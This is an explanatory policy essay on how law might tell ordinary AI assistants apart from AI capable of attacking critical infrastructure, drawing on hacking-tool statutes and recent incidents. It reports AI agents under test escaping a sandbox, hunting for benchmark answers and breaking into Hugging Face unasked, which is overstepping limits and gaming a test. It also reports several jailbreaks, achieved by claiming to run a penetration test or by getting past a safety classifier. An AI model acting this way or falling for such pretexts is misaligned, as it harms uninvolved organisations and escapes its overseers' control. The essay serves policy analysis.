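# How statutes might separate general-purpose AI assistants from AI capable of attacking critical infrastructure

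## What would a law have to tell apart?

A general-purpose AI assistant helps people with many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing and debugging computer code, and runs on an AI model trained on a very broad range of material. The most capable of these models can now also find weaknesses in software and work out how to use them. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe want to control AI that could help someone attack a power grid, a water system or a hospital, without restricting ordinary assistants. But the same model can run an ordinary assistant and be capable of helping with such an attack. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the cyber capabilities of advanced general-purpose models are "inherently dual-use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Meserole directs the Frontier Model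 Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so this description comes from the developers' side.

### The parts of an assistant

The word "AI" in a bill can refer to several things, including a model and a system built around models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since OpenAI built ChatGPT by combining several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content.

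A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. The second, post-training, shapes how it responds, and here the developer can train it to refuse some requests. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so there is no line of code for "hacking" that a regulator could order a company to delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists reliably removing dangerous capabilities from openly released models as an unsolved research problem.

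The developer places further safeguards around the model. Filters, often smaller AI models, block harmful requests and answers, and monitoring lets the company close the accounts of known attackers. These outer safeguards work only while the weights stay on the company's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", anybody can download it and run it without filters. Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards that remain as relatively easy to remove.

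A bare model only produces output. Software called scaffolding, or a harness, lets it make a plan, run commands, read the results and try again. With enough scaffolding, the model becomes an agent, which Bengio and colleagues define as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Programmers use such agents every day, but the harness also affects how dangerous a model is. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, told the House subcommittee that attackers have used less sophisticated models to find vulnerabilities by wrapping them in purpose-built harnesses (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). A statute that covers only the model would therefore miss part of what makes an attack possible, while one that covers the whole system would have to account for every change a user makes.

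### Office computers and pump controllers

A town's water utility, for example, has an office network that carries e-mail, bills and customer records. A second set of computers, which engineers call operational technology, starts the pumps, opens the valves and measures the pressure. The two are rarely fully separate, since managers like to see tank levels from their desks.

Suppose the program staff use to read those figures has a mistake that lets a specially formed request get past its login page. The mistake is a vulnerability, and the request, or the script that sends it, is an exploit. An intruder who breaks into only the office network can steal the billing records. To cut off the water, the intruder also needs a way to get from that network to the pump controllers and some understanding of the equipment there.

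Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to attack several government organisations in Mexico, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion and found no sign that the intruder had set out to reach operational technology. While searching the utility's office network on the intruder's instructions, Claude identified a server that linked the network to the operational technology, rated it a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords against it. None of them worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the operational technology was breached. Dragos concluded that the techniques were well known and that the AI added no new means of attacking industrial equipment, but that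 it sped up the work and pointed out a possible way in to an intruder with no evident knowledge of such equipment.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the US Congress defined critical infrastructure in *Critical infrastructures protection* (2001), now section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code, as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The definition, in subsection (e), contains no list, although the findings at the head of the section mention telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport. Somebody therefore has to judge whether losing a particular system or asset would do enough harm to make it critical.

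That judgement has varied widely over the years. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security's asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear power plants. A later, stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top class. Federal agencies, meanwhile, organise their work around sixteen whole sectors. In 2024 the government proposed a rule on reporting cyber incidents that would cover companies above a certain size in those sectors, even if they own nothing that meets the 2001 test. Other provisions use the same phrase but set a lower threshold. The Energy Secretary's emergency powers over the electricity grid, for example, require only that the loss of a system would "negatively affect" security, the economy or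 public health.

The European Union defines critical infrastructure by the services it supports. Directive 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical entities, defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". A service is essential if it is crucial to vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. An annex lists eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and food. Digital infrastructure includes providers of cloud computing and data centres, the kinds of business whose machines run AI assistants. The definition does not require harm on a national scale. Member states consider scale later, when they identify their critical entities (the deadline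 was 17 July 2026) and weigh factors such as the number of users and the area an incident could affect.

These differences affect how many AI assistants a law would cover. In a bill on AI capable of attacking "critical infrastructure", an attack might mean disabling one of 88 American assets or breaking into the billing office of any sizeable company in sixteen sectors. Far more assistants could help with the break-in. AI developers also cannot simply look up which assets have priority, because Congress required that list to be classified.

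### Three meanings of "capable of attacking"

The rest of the phrase is no clearer. First, it can mean that a model advises and a person attacks. The person asks how a piece of industrial software works, or asks for a script, and then decides what to do with the answer. Joyce reported that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and had planned to use it on a mass scale before Google and the maker got it fixed. Google had seen no other confirmed case of this kind by June 2026, though Joyce expected there were others. Meserole described relatively unskilled criminals who develop and sell ransomware with AI help. In cases like these the model contributes only words and code, and much depends on how far its help went beyond what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

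"Capable of attacking" can also mean that the AI carries out the attack itself. A person names a target, and an agent probes it, finds a way in and moves through the network. In November 2026, as Habertürk reported in *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were using ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing tool, against sectors including energy and health. ARTEX can get from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to the Hindustan Times article *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, a further FBI notice on 5 December described campaigns in which AI tools carried out several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement, and the targets included critical infrastructure organisations. Both articles describe break-ins and stolen data, but not damage to physical equipment. The Monterrey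 intrusion falls somewhere between advice and autonomous attack, because a person gave the orders and Claude did most of the technical work.

The remaining meaning involves no attacker. An AI that helps regulate the pressure in water mains can fail, and the failure may do as much harm as sabotage. The EU's AI Act covers this case by listing as high-risk any AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive 2022/2557, as Mondaq notes in *The EU AI Act*. The European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a system in scope. It excludes an AI that monitors an energy grid's data traffic for intruders, because that system serves only cybersecurity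 and runs independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An amending regulation of July 2026 deferred the Act's duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ in *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

Such rules apply to components with a declared role in a control system. A chatbot that an intruder consults from another country has no declared role. A law against AI-assisted attacks therefore has to address both AI that advises attackers and AI agents that carry out attacks, and a definition that fits one may not fit the other.

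### Why lawmakers want a line, and where it could go

A law that imposes a duty, licence or ban must define what it covers. If it requires companies to test dangerous models before release, a company must be able to tell beforehand whether its model is one of them, especially where a wrong guess carries a criminal penalty. Even under a voluntary scheme, someone has to decide which models are covered. In the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Andy Ogles, describes an executive order that President Trump had signed two days before the hearing. It calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to certain frontier models, the most capable of their time.

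Ogles asked the subcommittee to imagine Chinese state hackers, already at work inside power and water systems, with a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team. Such intrusions do not depend on AI. Combs (2026), in *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond*, wrote in September that hacks linked to Iran had affected water systems throughout the United States, and did not attribute them to AI. But AI may change which targets attackers choose. Meserole argued that small utilities and clinics with weak defences were often not worth a skilled attacker's time, but that will probably change as more of the work is automated.

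A law with too wide a scope would take in a large part of the software industry. Jack Cable, whose company secures AI-written code, told the hearing that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, by Google's own account, and that GitHub, a service where programmers store and share their work, had reported fourteen times more code committed in 2026 than in 2025. Assistants that write code also look for errors in it, and some of those errors are vulnerabilities. A statute that covered every AI able to find a flaw in a program would therefore cover ordinary debugging. Both defensive and offensive tools rely on automated vulnerability discovery, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of the defensive ones and so weaken national security.

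A legislature could draw the line in five main ways. The first is by purpose, covering only systems built or sold for breaking into computers. The second is by size, which is easier to measure, covering models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation or developers with more than a fixed revenue. The third is by potential harm, covering any model that could materially help cause a harm described in the law, such as mass casualties or the loss of a power grid. The fourth is by measured capability, covering models that succeed at specified hacking exercises. The fifth is by access, regulating who may use a model, with which safeguards, and who may hold its weights. The US government regulated access in June 2026 when it applied export law to two AI models.

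## Do attackers and defenders need different help from an AI?

People who secure a computer system do much of the same work as people who break into it. At the water utility described above, staff read tank levels through a program with a flaw in its login page. An attacker would need several stages of work to get from that program's source code to the pumps, and at each stage somebody has a legitimate reason to want an AI's help. A hostile user might still stand out by working without the system owner's authorisation, by the choice or number of targets, or by trying to hide.

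### From source code to pumps

Programmers read code all day, so a request to explain how a login page works is no sign of hostile intent. But an AI developer cannot easily build an assistant that can explain code and not find flaws in it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for the AI security start-up Corridor, told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that a model that writes code has to be able to find flaws in code to check its own work.

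The program's makers want to find the login flaw before anybody else does. So do independent researchers, some of whom earn rewards for reporting such flaws. The choice of target does little to distinguish attackers from defenders at this stage, since much of the world's software is open-source and anybody may study it without permission. Google's Big Sleep agent found about twenty previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs in 2025, according to Meserole, and Google reported them. An attacker could have run the same search and kept the results secret. The scale of a search is no better guide, because defenders run large searches too. Stamos says the security company Palo Alto Networks spent about a million dollars running Anthropic's Mythos model over its own code.

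After finding a flaw, the next step is to prove that it matters. A maintainer with a hundred bug reports needs to know which ones an intruder could use, and often writes a short demonstration, called a proof of concept, to find out. An attacker needs something similar that works reliably on other people's machines. According to Stamos, Anthropic tried to separate the two by letting its public model, Fable, look for individual flaws, while training it to refuse offensive work and adding a classifier to catch malicious requests. Mythos, which was available only to selected users, would write complete exploits. Amazon's testers got past Fable's classifier and obtained individual flaws and some proof-of-concept code, but they did not get it to search a large program at length and produce a full attack. Stamos considered this a reasonable dispute over a standard that nobody had defined, and noted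 that competing models would do the same work without any trick. A proof of concept and a complete exploit differ in degree, so a law that relied on the difference would have to define the limit.

Weaknesses that are harmless alone can be serious together. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI has described AI-driven attacks that link several small configuration mistakes until they reach administrator control. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack them and report the results, link weaknesses in the same way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants to make AI help with this testing widely available. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes a plan for approved "red" agents that test networks and look for vulnerabilities. The target is now a live system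 with an owner, so permission matters. That permission is normally a contract, which the model is not given.

The tester then moves from one machine to the next to learn how far an intruder could get. Concealment is a poor sign of an attacker at this stage, because some testers hide on purpose to check whether the customer's staff would notice them, and the AI tools now popular with attackers hardly hide at all. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that these tools give up stealth for speed. The number of victims is a better sign, since few honest testers work on hundreds of unrelated organisations at once. An AI provider will notice that only if the attacker sends all the work through accounts the provider can link to each other.

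### What it takes to damage equipment

The chain ends at the pumps, whose settings utility engineers change as part of their job. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), but most attackers lack knowledge of the physical process. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder altered valve settings and destroyed the refrigeration compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The attack took more knowledge of refrigeration than of computers. By contrast, ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants that its developers got to spread by USB stick, but they left the part meant to interfere with the water unfinished, and a coding error makes the malware delete itself before that part can run.

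AI can supply the part of this knowledge that manuals contain. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation for the water utility's industrial software. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported tests in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies against the controllers that water utilities use. Attackers are already trying something similar. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, describes a joint warning from the US National Security Agency and other agencies about attacks on Siemens controllers. But an attacker has to get knowledge specific to one plant, such as which valve feeds which tank, from the plant itself. So AI probably shortens the years of learning that have kept such attacks rare, without removing the need for inside information.

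Even someone who uses this knowledge is not necessarily an attacker. A safety engineer has to know which settings would wreck a compressor to prevent those settings from being used.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's tools to automate break-ins at major companies and foreign governments, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging cybercrime* (2025). The think tank FDD (2025) lists critical infrastructure among the targets and says the hackers "tricked" Claude into helping.

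@IT's *Claudeが“司令塔”となってメキシコ公共機関をサイバー攻撃* reports that the Monterrey intruder, who had no advanced technical skills, also relied on deception, presenting the work as a legitimate penetration test. Claude then assembled about 17,000 lines of attack software from published methods and corrected it as results came back. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used for the less obviously dangerous task of analysing and summarising the stolen data. OpenAI banned the accounts, but told Infosecurity Magazine, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, that such analysis is "inherently dual use" because people who investigate break-ins need it too.

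Since the summer of 2026, attackers have not needed to build such software themselves. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) traces ARTEX to a developer who published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October, after criminals had started using it. Copies still circulate. ARTEX contains no AI model and sends requests to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Installations controlled by attackers most often used Chinese models. According to the FBI, this is because DeepSeek's Flash models are capable and cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

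Official assessments agree that these tools have changed the speed of attacks more than their nature. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports "numerous" incidents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations, but finds that attackers use the same techniques on the same vulnerabilities as before. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. In Britain, the NCSC has recorded intrusions and disrupted operations since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that attackers mostly used weak passwords, exposed systems and other results of years of neglect, rather than new bugs or known bugs that lacked a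 patch.

Some of the reported damage is uncertain. The FBI's alert says a compromise at the backup service ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, that figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. The theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions is better established. The Hindustan Times reports that US officials also suspect hackers linked to China used ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, but that the agencies have not confirmed this.

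Officials fear worse attacks. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI models capable of devastating attacks were only months away, according to USSC, an Australian research centre. The NCSC expects Britain to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The article also mentions an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Britain and EU governments blamed Russia's security service for that attack, which the article does not connect with AI. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. The autumn attacks fit the prediction about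 those other groups, but they offer little evidence of what a state could do to a power grid with the best models.

### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable, unreleased research model. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. One test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to turn known vulnerabilities in real software into working exploits (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

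The agents looked for the answers instead. They used a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox's software to reach the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. They broke in by combining login details left exposed online with flaws in the company's systems. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only on 19 July.

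The incident proves that a model can carry out a whole intrusion against a real technology company without human direction, but not that an ordinary assistant would. OpenAI stresses that its products run under different conditions, and the agents' target was an AI company's servers, not industrial equipment. In a similar case, agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also with safeguards off, acted maliciously on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute saw no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing. But people can also run downloaded open-weight models without safeguards.

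The case also complicates the idea of authorisation. OpenAI had every right to run the test, and its staff had told the models to pursue "advanced exploitation", Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it. Permission to hack therefore has to cover each target, even when the person giving the instructions is honest.

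### Would restrictions leave systems unpatched?

Many defenders think restricting capable models would do more harm than good. Stamos organised an open letter to this effect after the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June. He thinks that by 2025 models were better than nearly all human experts at finding bugs, and far cheaper. Attackers can use rival models, including Chinese open-weight ones, so a restriction mostly takes tools away from people who obey it and leaves the flaws they would have found unfixed. Stamos works for a company that sells AI security, but the FBI's finding that attackers prefer Chinese models supports his point. Meserole adds that AI can write and test patches and speed up their installation. Hugging Face itself detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with AI, and Willison sees the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models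 is hurting software security.

The argument works best for companies that can update their software within days, which a water utility often cannot do. Older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security controls, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, and many in the energy sector were never meant to connect to the internet. Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the risk to unpatched systems, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's threat analysts, quoted in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), report that attackers now use AI to automate turning a patch into an attack on machines that still lack it. Patching too hastily can also cause problems. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a series of outages in November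 to organisations that rushed out updates for fear of AI attacks.

This reply shows that finding more bugs will not by itself protect slow operators. Restrictions might not protect them either, because they would still face attackers with open models. The NCSC's findings weaken both positions. If most of the autumn's break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed systems, keeping the best models from attackers would have prevented few of them, and a defender who used such a model only to hunt for new bugs would have missed those weaknesses. Stamos himself doubts that anyone can "patch our way out", and wants defenders to use AI to detect and respond to attacks as well. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, would rather remove every service and connection that people do not need, so that attackers have less to reach. That advice suits a small utility better than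 a faster stream of patches, and it does not require access to a frontier model.

### Is authorisation the only real difference?

Lack of authorisation is the only possible sign of hostile use that matters at every stage where somebody touches a live system. A hired tester and an intruder may send the same commands to the same server, and only the owner's consent separates them. But a model usually has only the user's word that the owner consented. The Monterrey intruder got Claude's help by claiming to be a tester. According to Constantin, the FBI warned in December that attackers may even label their network traffic "authorized".

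Other differences help less. No customer hires a tester to demand a ransom or destroy the pumps, so a request for help with either shows malicious intent. But an attacker can avoid such requests by asking only for the earlier steps, one at a time, each of which looks like ordinary work. In the first stages, when a person studies public code, often no owner's permission is needed, and attackers and defenders differ only in what they later do with the results.

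Authorisation is therefore the main difference, though not quite the only one. Testing a model's abilities cannot show whether its user is authorised, so somebody has to check that separately. A provider can find out whether a customer works for a utility and which systems that customer may test, but nobody can do this for a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

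## Can the law go by purpose, as it does with hacking tools?

For about forty years, computer-crime law has distinguished security testers from intruders mostly by authorisation. The oldest laws punish the break-in, regardless of the tool used. Later laws also punish people who supply tools for crime, and nearly all of these laws distinguish criminal tools from ordinary ones by purpose.

### Laws that punish only the break-in

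The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its first offence, in govinfo's official text, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, covers anyone who has "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access" and obtained protected government information. Other offences cover stealing data, damaging systems, trading in passwords and extortion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* explains that people who attempt these crimes, conspire to commit them or help with them can also be guilty. But apart from its ban on trading in passwords, the Act does not make it a crime to make or sell a hacking tool.

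Prison sentences can depend on the harm an act causes or risks. Section 3ZA of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, sets a maximum of 14 years for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage. The maximum rises to life if the act endangers people's lives or health, or seriously damages national security, as an attack on a hospital or a water supply easily could.

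Laws of this kind apply to AI-assisted attacks without amendment, and legislators don't have to define a dangerous model. But someone has to catch the attacker. Executive Order 14409 devotes a section to criminal enforcement, but such enforcement is of little use against an unidentified intruder like the one in Monterrey, or against one who works for a foreign state.

### Offences of making and selling tools

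Punishing suppliers of hacking tools lets the police act before a break-in. The Convention on Cybercrime, which Council of Europe members and several other states signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to punish them. Article 6 covers people who make, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of the convention's offences, such as illegal access or seriously hindering a computer system. It applies only if they act without right and intend somebody to use the program for such an offence. The article excludes liability where the purpose is something else, such as authorised testing or the protection of a computer system.

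The word "primarily" in the treaty was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), it will usually exclude dual-use devices, though the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Germany carried out its obligation in August 2007 with section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section punishes anyone who prepares for data spying or interception by making, obtaining or passing on programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Security professionals use many programs that could also be used to commit these offences. Within weeks, the magazine TecChannel had filed a criminal complaint against the government's IT security agency for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper, as Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007) reports.

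Three people challenged the section before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a penetration-testing firm. Another taught computer science in Berlin and gave students security tools such as the network scanner nmap, despite having heard that a few students misused such tools. The third was a Linux user who had installed nmap. In BVerfG (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because the section did not apply to anything the three had described.

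The court began with the ordinary meaning of "purpose". A purpose is something that a person aims at, so a program does not have a criminal purpose just because it is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. Somebody must have developed or modified it intending to use it for crime. That intention must also be visible, either in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Applying the section to programs because they are suitable for crime would stretch it beyond its wording, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

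The testing firm was a harder case, because it also took malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that somebody had probably written those programs for crime, but the firm was not preparing an offence, because it ran them with its customers' consent. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had argued that a program has no definite purpose of its own, because its purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. The court avoided this difficulty by looking at the developer's intentions.

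Britain's hacking-tool offence does not require the program to have a criminal purpose. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any article, including any program or electronic data. A person commits the offence by supplying an article intending somebody to use it for computer misuse, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

How far the law reaches depends on the meaning of "likely". Sellers of ordinary software face little risk if it means that a particular customer will probably use the article to commit a crime. But if it only means that at least one customer will probably do so, every large AI company is at risk, since each knows that some of its users have tried. A court would probably avoid that result. A company that offers only remote access might also argue that it supplies no article, though an exploit that its model writes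 for a user is certainly electronic data.

The United States has no general offence of this kind, but Congress has banned tools for eavesdropping and for getting around copy protection. The wiretap-device ban, section 2512 of title 18, covers anyone who makes or sells a device and knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Because the test is what the design is useful for, a maker with innocent intentions can still break the law. Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) lists exemptions for communications companies in the normal course of business and for government employees and contractors. A device that is legal to sell can still be illegal to advertise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, the section bans advertisements that promote any device for secret interception.

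Section 1201(a)(2) of the *Copyright Law of the United States* sets out three alternatives, any of which is enough. Nobody may supply a technology, product, service or component that is "primarily designed or produced" to get around a lock on a copyrighted work. The same applies if the thing has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for that use. A supplier therefore cannot escape by pointing to innocent design documents if the advertisements tell buyers to break locks. (Export law has a related phrase, "specially designed", for some of the items it controls.)

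### Makers whose customers break the law

The maker of a legal tool might still be liable for what customers do with it. The best-known American rulings on this come from copyright disputes. They do not govern hacking cases, but they address much the same problem.

Film studios sued Sony because people who bought its Betamax video recorder used it to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Sony was not liable. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a seller is not liable merely for selling a product that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most people taped programmes to watch them later, which the Court found lawful.

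Two file-sharing companies, Grokster and StreamCast, relied on this rule twenty years later. People could use their free software to share Shakespeare's plays as well as copyrighted songs. But according to the ruling (FindLaw), a study for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, a figure the companies disputed. The Court held unanimously in 2005 that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", whatever lawful uses the product has. It inferred that object from what the companies did. They had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, which would not have been enough on its own, but they had also courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that copyright holders had sued, and their advertising income grew as people shared more files.

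In March 2026 the Court narrowed liability again. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court held unanimously that Cox was not liable because it had neither induced the copying nor provided a service tailored to it. Cox's knowledge of the copying made no difference. Two justices would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, though they found no proof that Cox had meant to help.

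The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the decision to matter for AI companies (*Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox*, 2026). In *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026), the law professors Cotropia and Gibson defend the ruling by comparing Cox to a power company or a shop that sells network cables, neither of which has to judge its customers' plans. They think any other line would be impossible to administer. Ochoa objects that Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas Cox kept serving its subscribers and could have stopped. An AI company is even less like the cable shop, because it can examine each request and refuse to answer it. The analogy with a power company doesn't seem very convincing either if the AI company knows that an account belongs to an intruder and keeps serving it.

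The Court was equally cautious in June. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China persecutes, had accused the technology company Cisco of helping the Chinese government repress them. The Court held that federal courts cannot create new private claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law on violations of international law, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not extend to aiding and abetting (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticises the decision for leaving such claims without effective examination under federal law.

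Neither ruling prevents Congress from making AI developers liable for their users' attacks. The majority in the Cox case observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily does so expressly. A bill with that aim should therefore state the liability explicitly.

### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also goes by purpose, but it starts from the opposite presumption. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, does not depend on a list, so it already covers poisons nobody has invented yet. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine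 to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into bombs.

The conditions on type and quantity let inspectors check more than the holder's stated purpose. If a laboratory says that it does medical research, a tonne of nerve agent in its storeroom would be strong evidence against that claim.

Applied to AI, such a rule would ban any model with offensive cyber capability unless its holder had a lawful purpose and the type and quantity were consistent with that purpose. The "type" condition applies fairly well to AI. An assistant that the general public uses for letters and everyday programming has little need to write complete exploits, and Anthropic made roughly this distinction when it kept that ability for the selected users of Mythos. "Quantity" is harder to apply, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost,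 and a single copy can attack many systems. The law might instead limit how many organisations one user may target, but only a provider that runs the model on its own servers could enforce that limit.

### Three products under the same tests

Suppose three products are on the market:

- A mainstream assistant drafts letters, debugs code and is very good at finding flaws in software. Its developer forbids attacks and tries to block them.
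- A crime chatbot is for sale on a criminal forum, where the seller advertises it as a help with break-ins. It may be no more than an open-weight model that the seller has renamed and trained not to refuse.
- A testing agent breaks into networks automatically, and a security company sells it to businesses that want to test their own.

Several of the tests above concern eavesdropping, copyright infringement or poisoning. The comparison below replaces those subjects with unauthorised access to computers.

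| Test | Mainstream assistant | Crime chatbot | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Offence only by a user who breaks in | Offence by the user, and by the seller if complicit | Offence only by a user without the owner's consent |
| Budapest Article 6 and German section 202c | No offence | Offence by the seller | No offence if made and sold for authorised testing |
| British section 3A | No offence, unless "likely" includes misuse by any customer | Offence by the seller | Offence if the seller believes that misuse is likely |
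| "Primarily useful" (wiretap ban) | No offence | Illegal to advertise; illegal to sell if the design mainly suits break-ins | Uncertain without an exemption for testers |
| Three-part test (section 1201) | No offence | Offence through marketing alone | Probably no offence, because the main market is lawful |
| Sony, Grokster and Cox | Developer not liable | Seller liable for inducement | Seller not liable unless it courts criminals |
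| General-purpose criterion | Legal if type and quantity fit | Illegal | Legal if type and quantity fit |

The crime chatbot is easy to classify because its seller has to tell criminal customers what it is for, and the advertisement then proves the purpose. The German court's reading also separates this seller, who modified the model for crime, from the developer, who released the original model for general use. A more careful seller could describe the same chatbot as a tool for security research. A court would then have to find the real purpose in the program's design or in the seller's dealings with customers.

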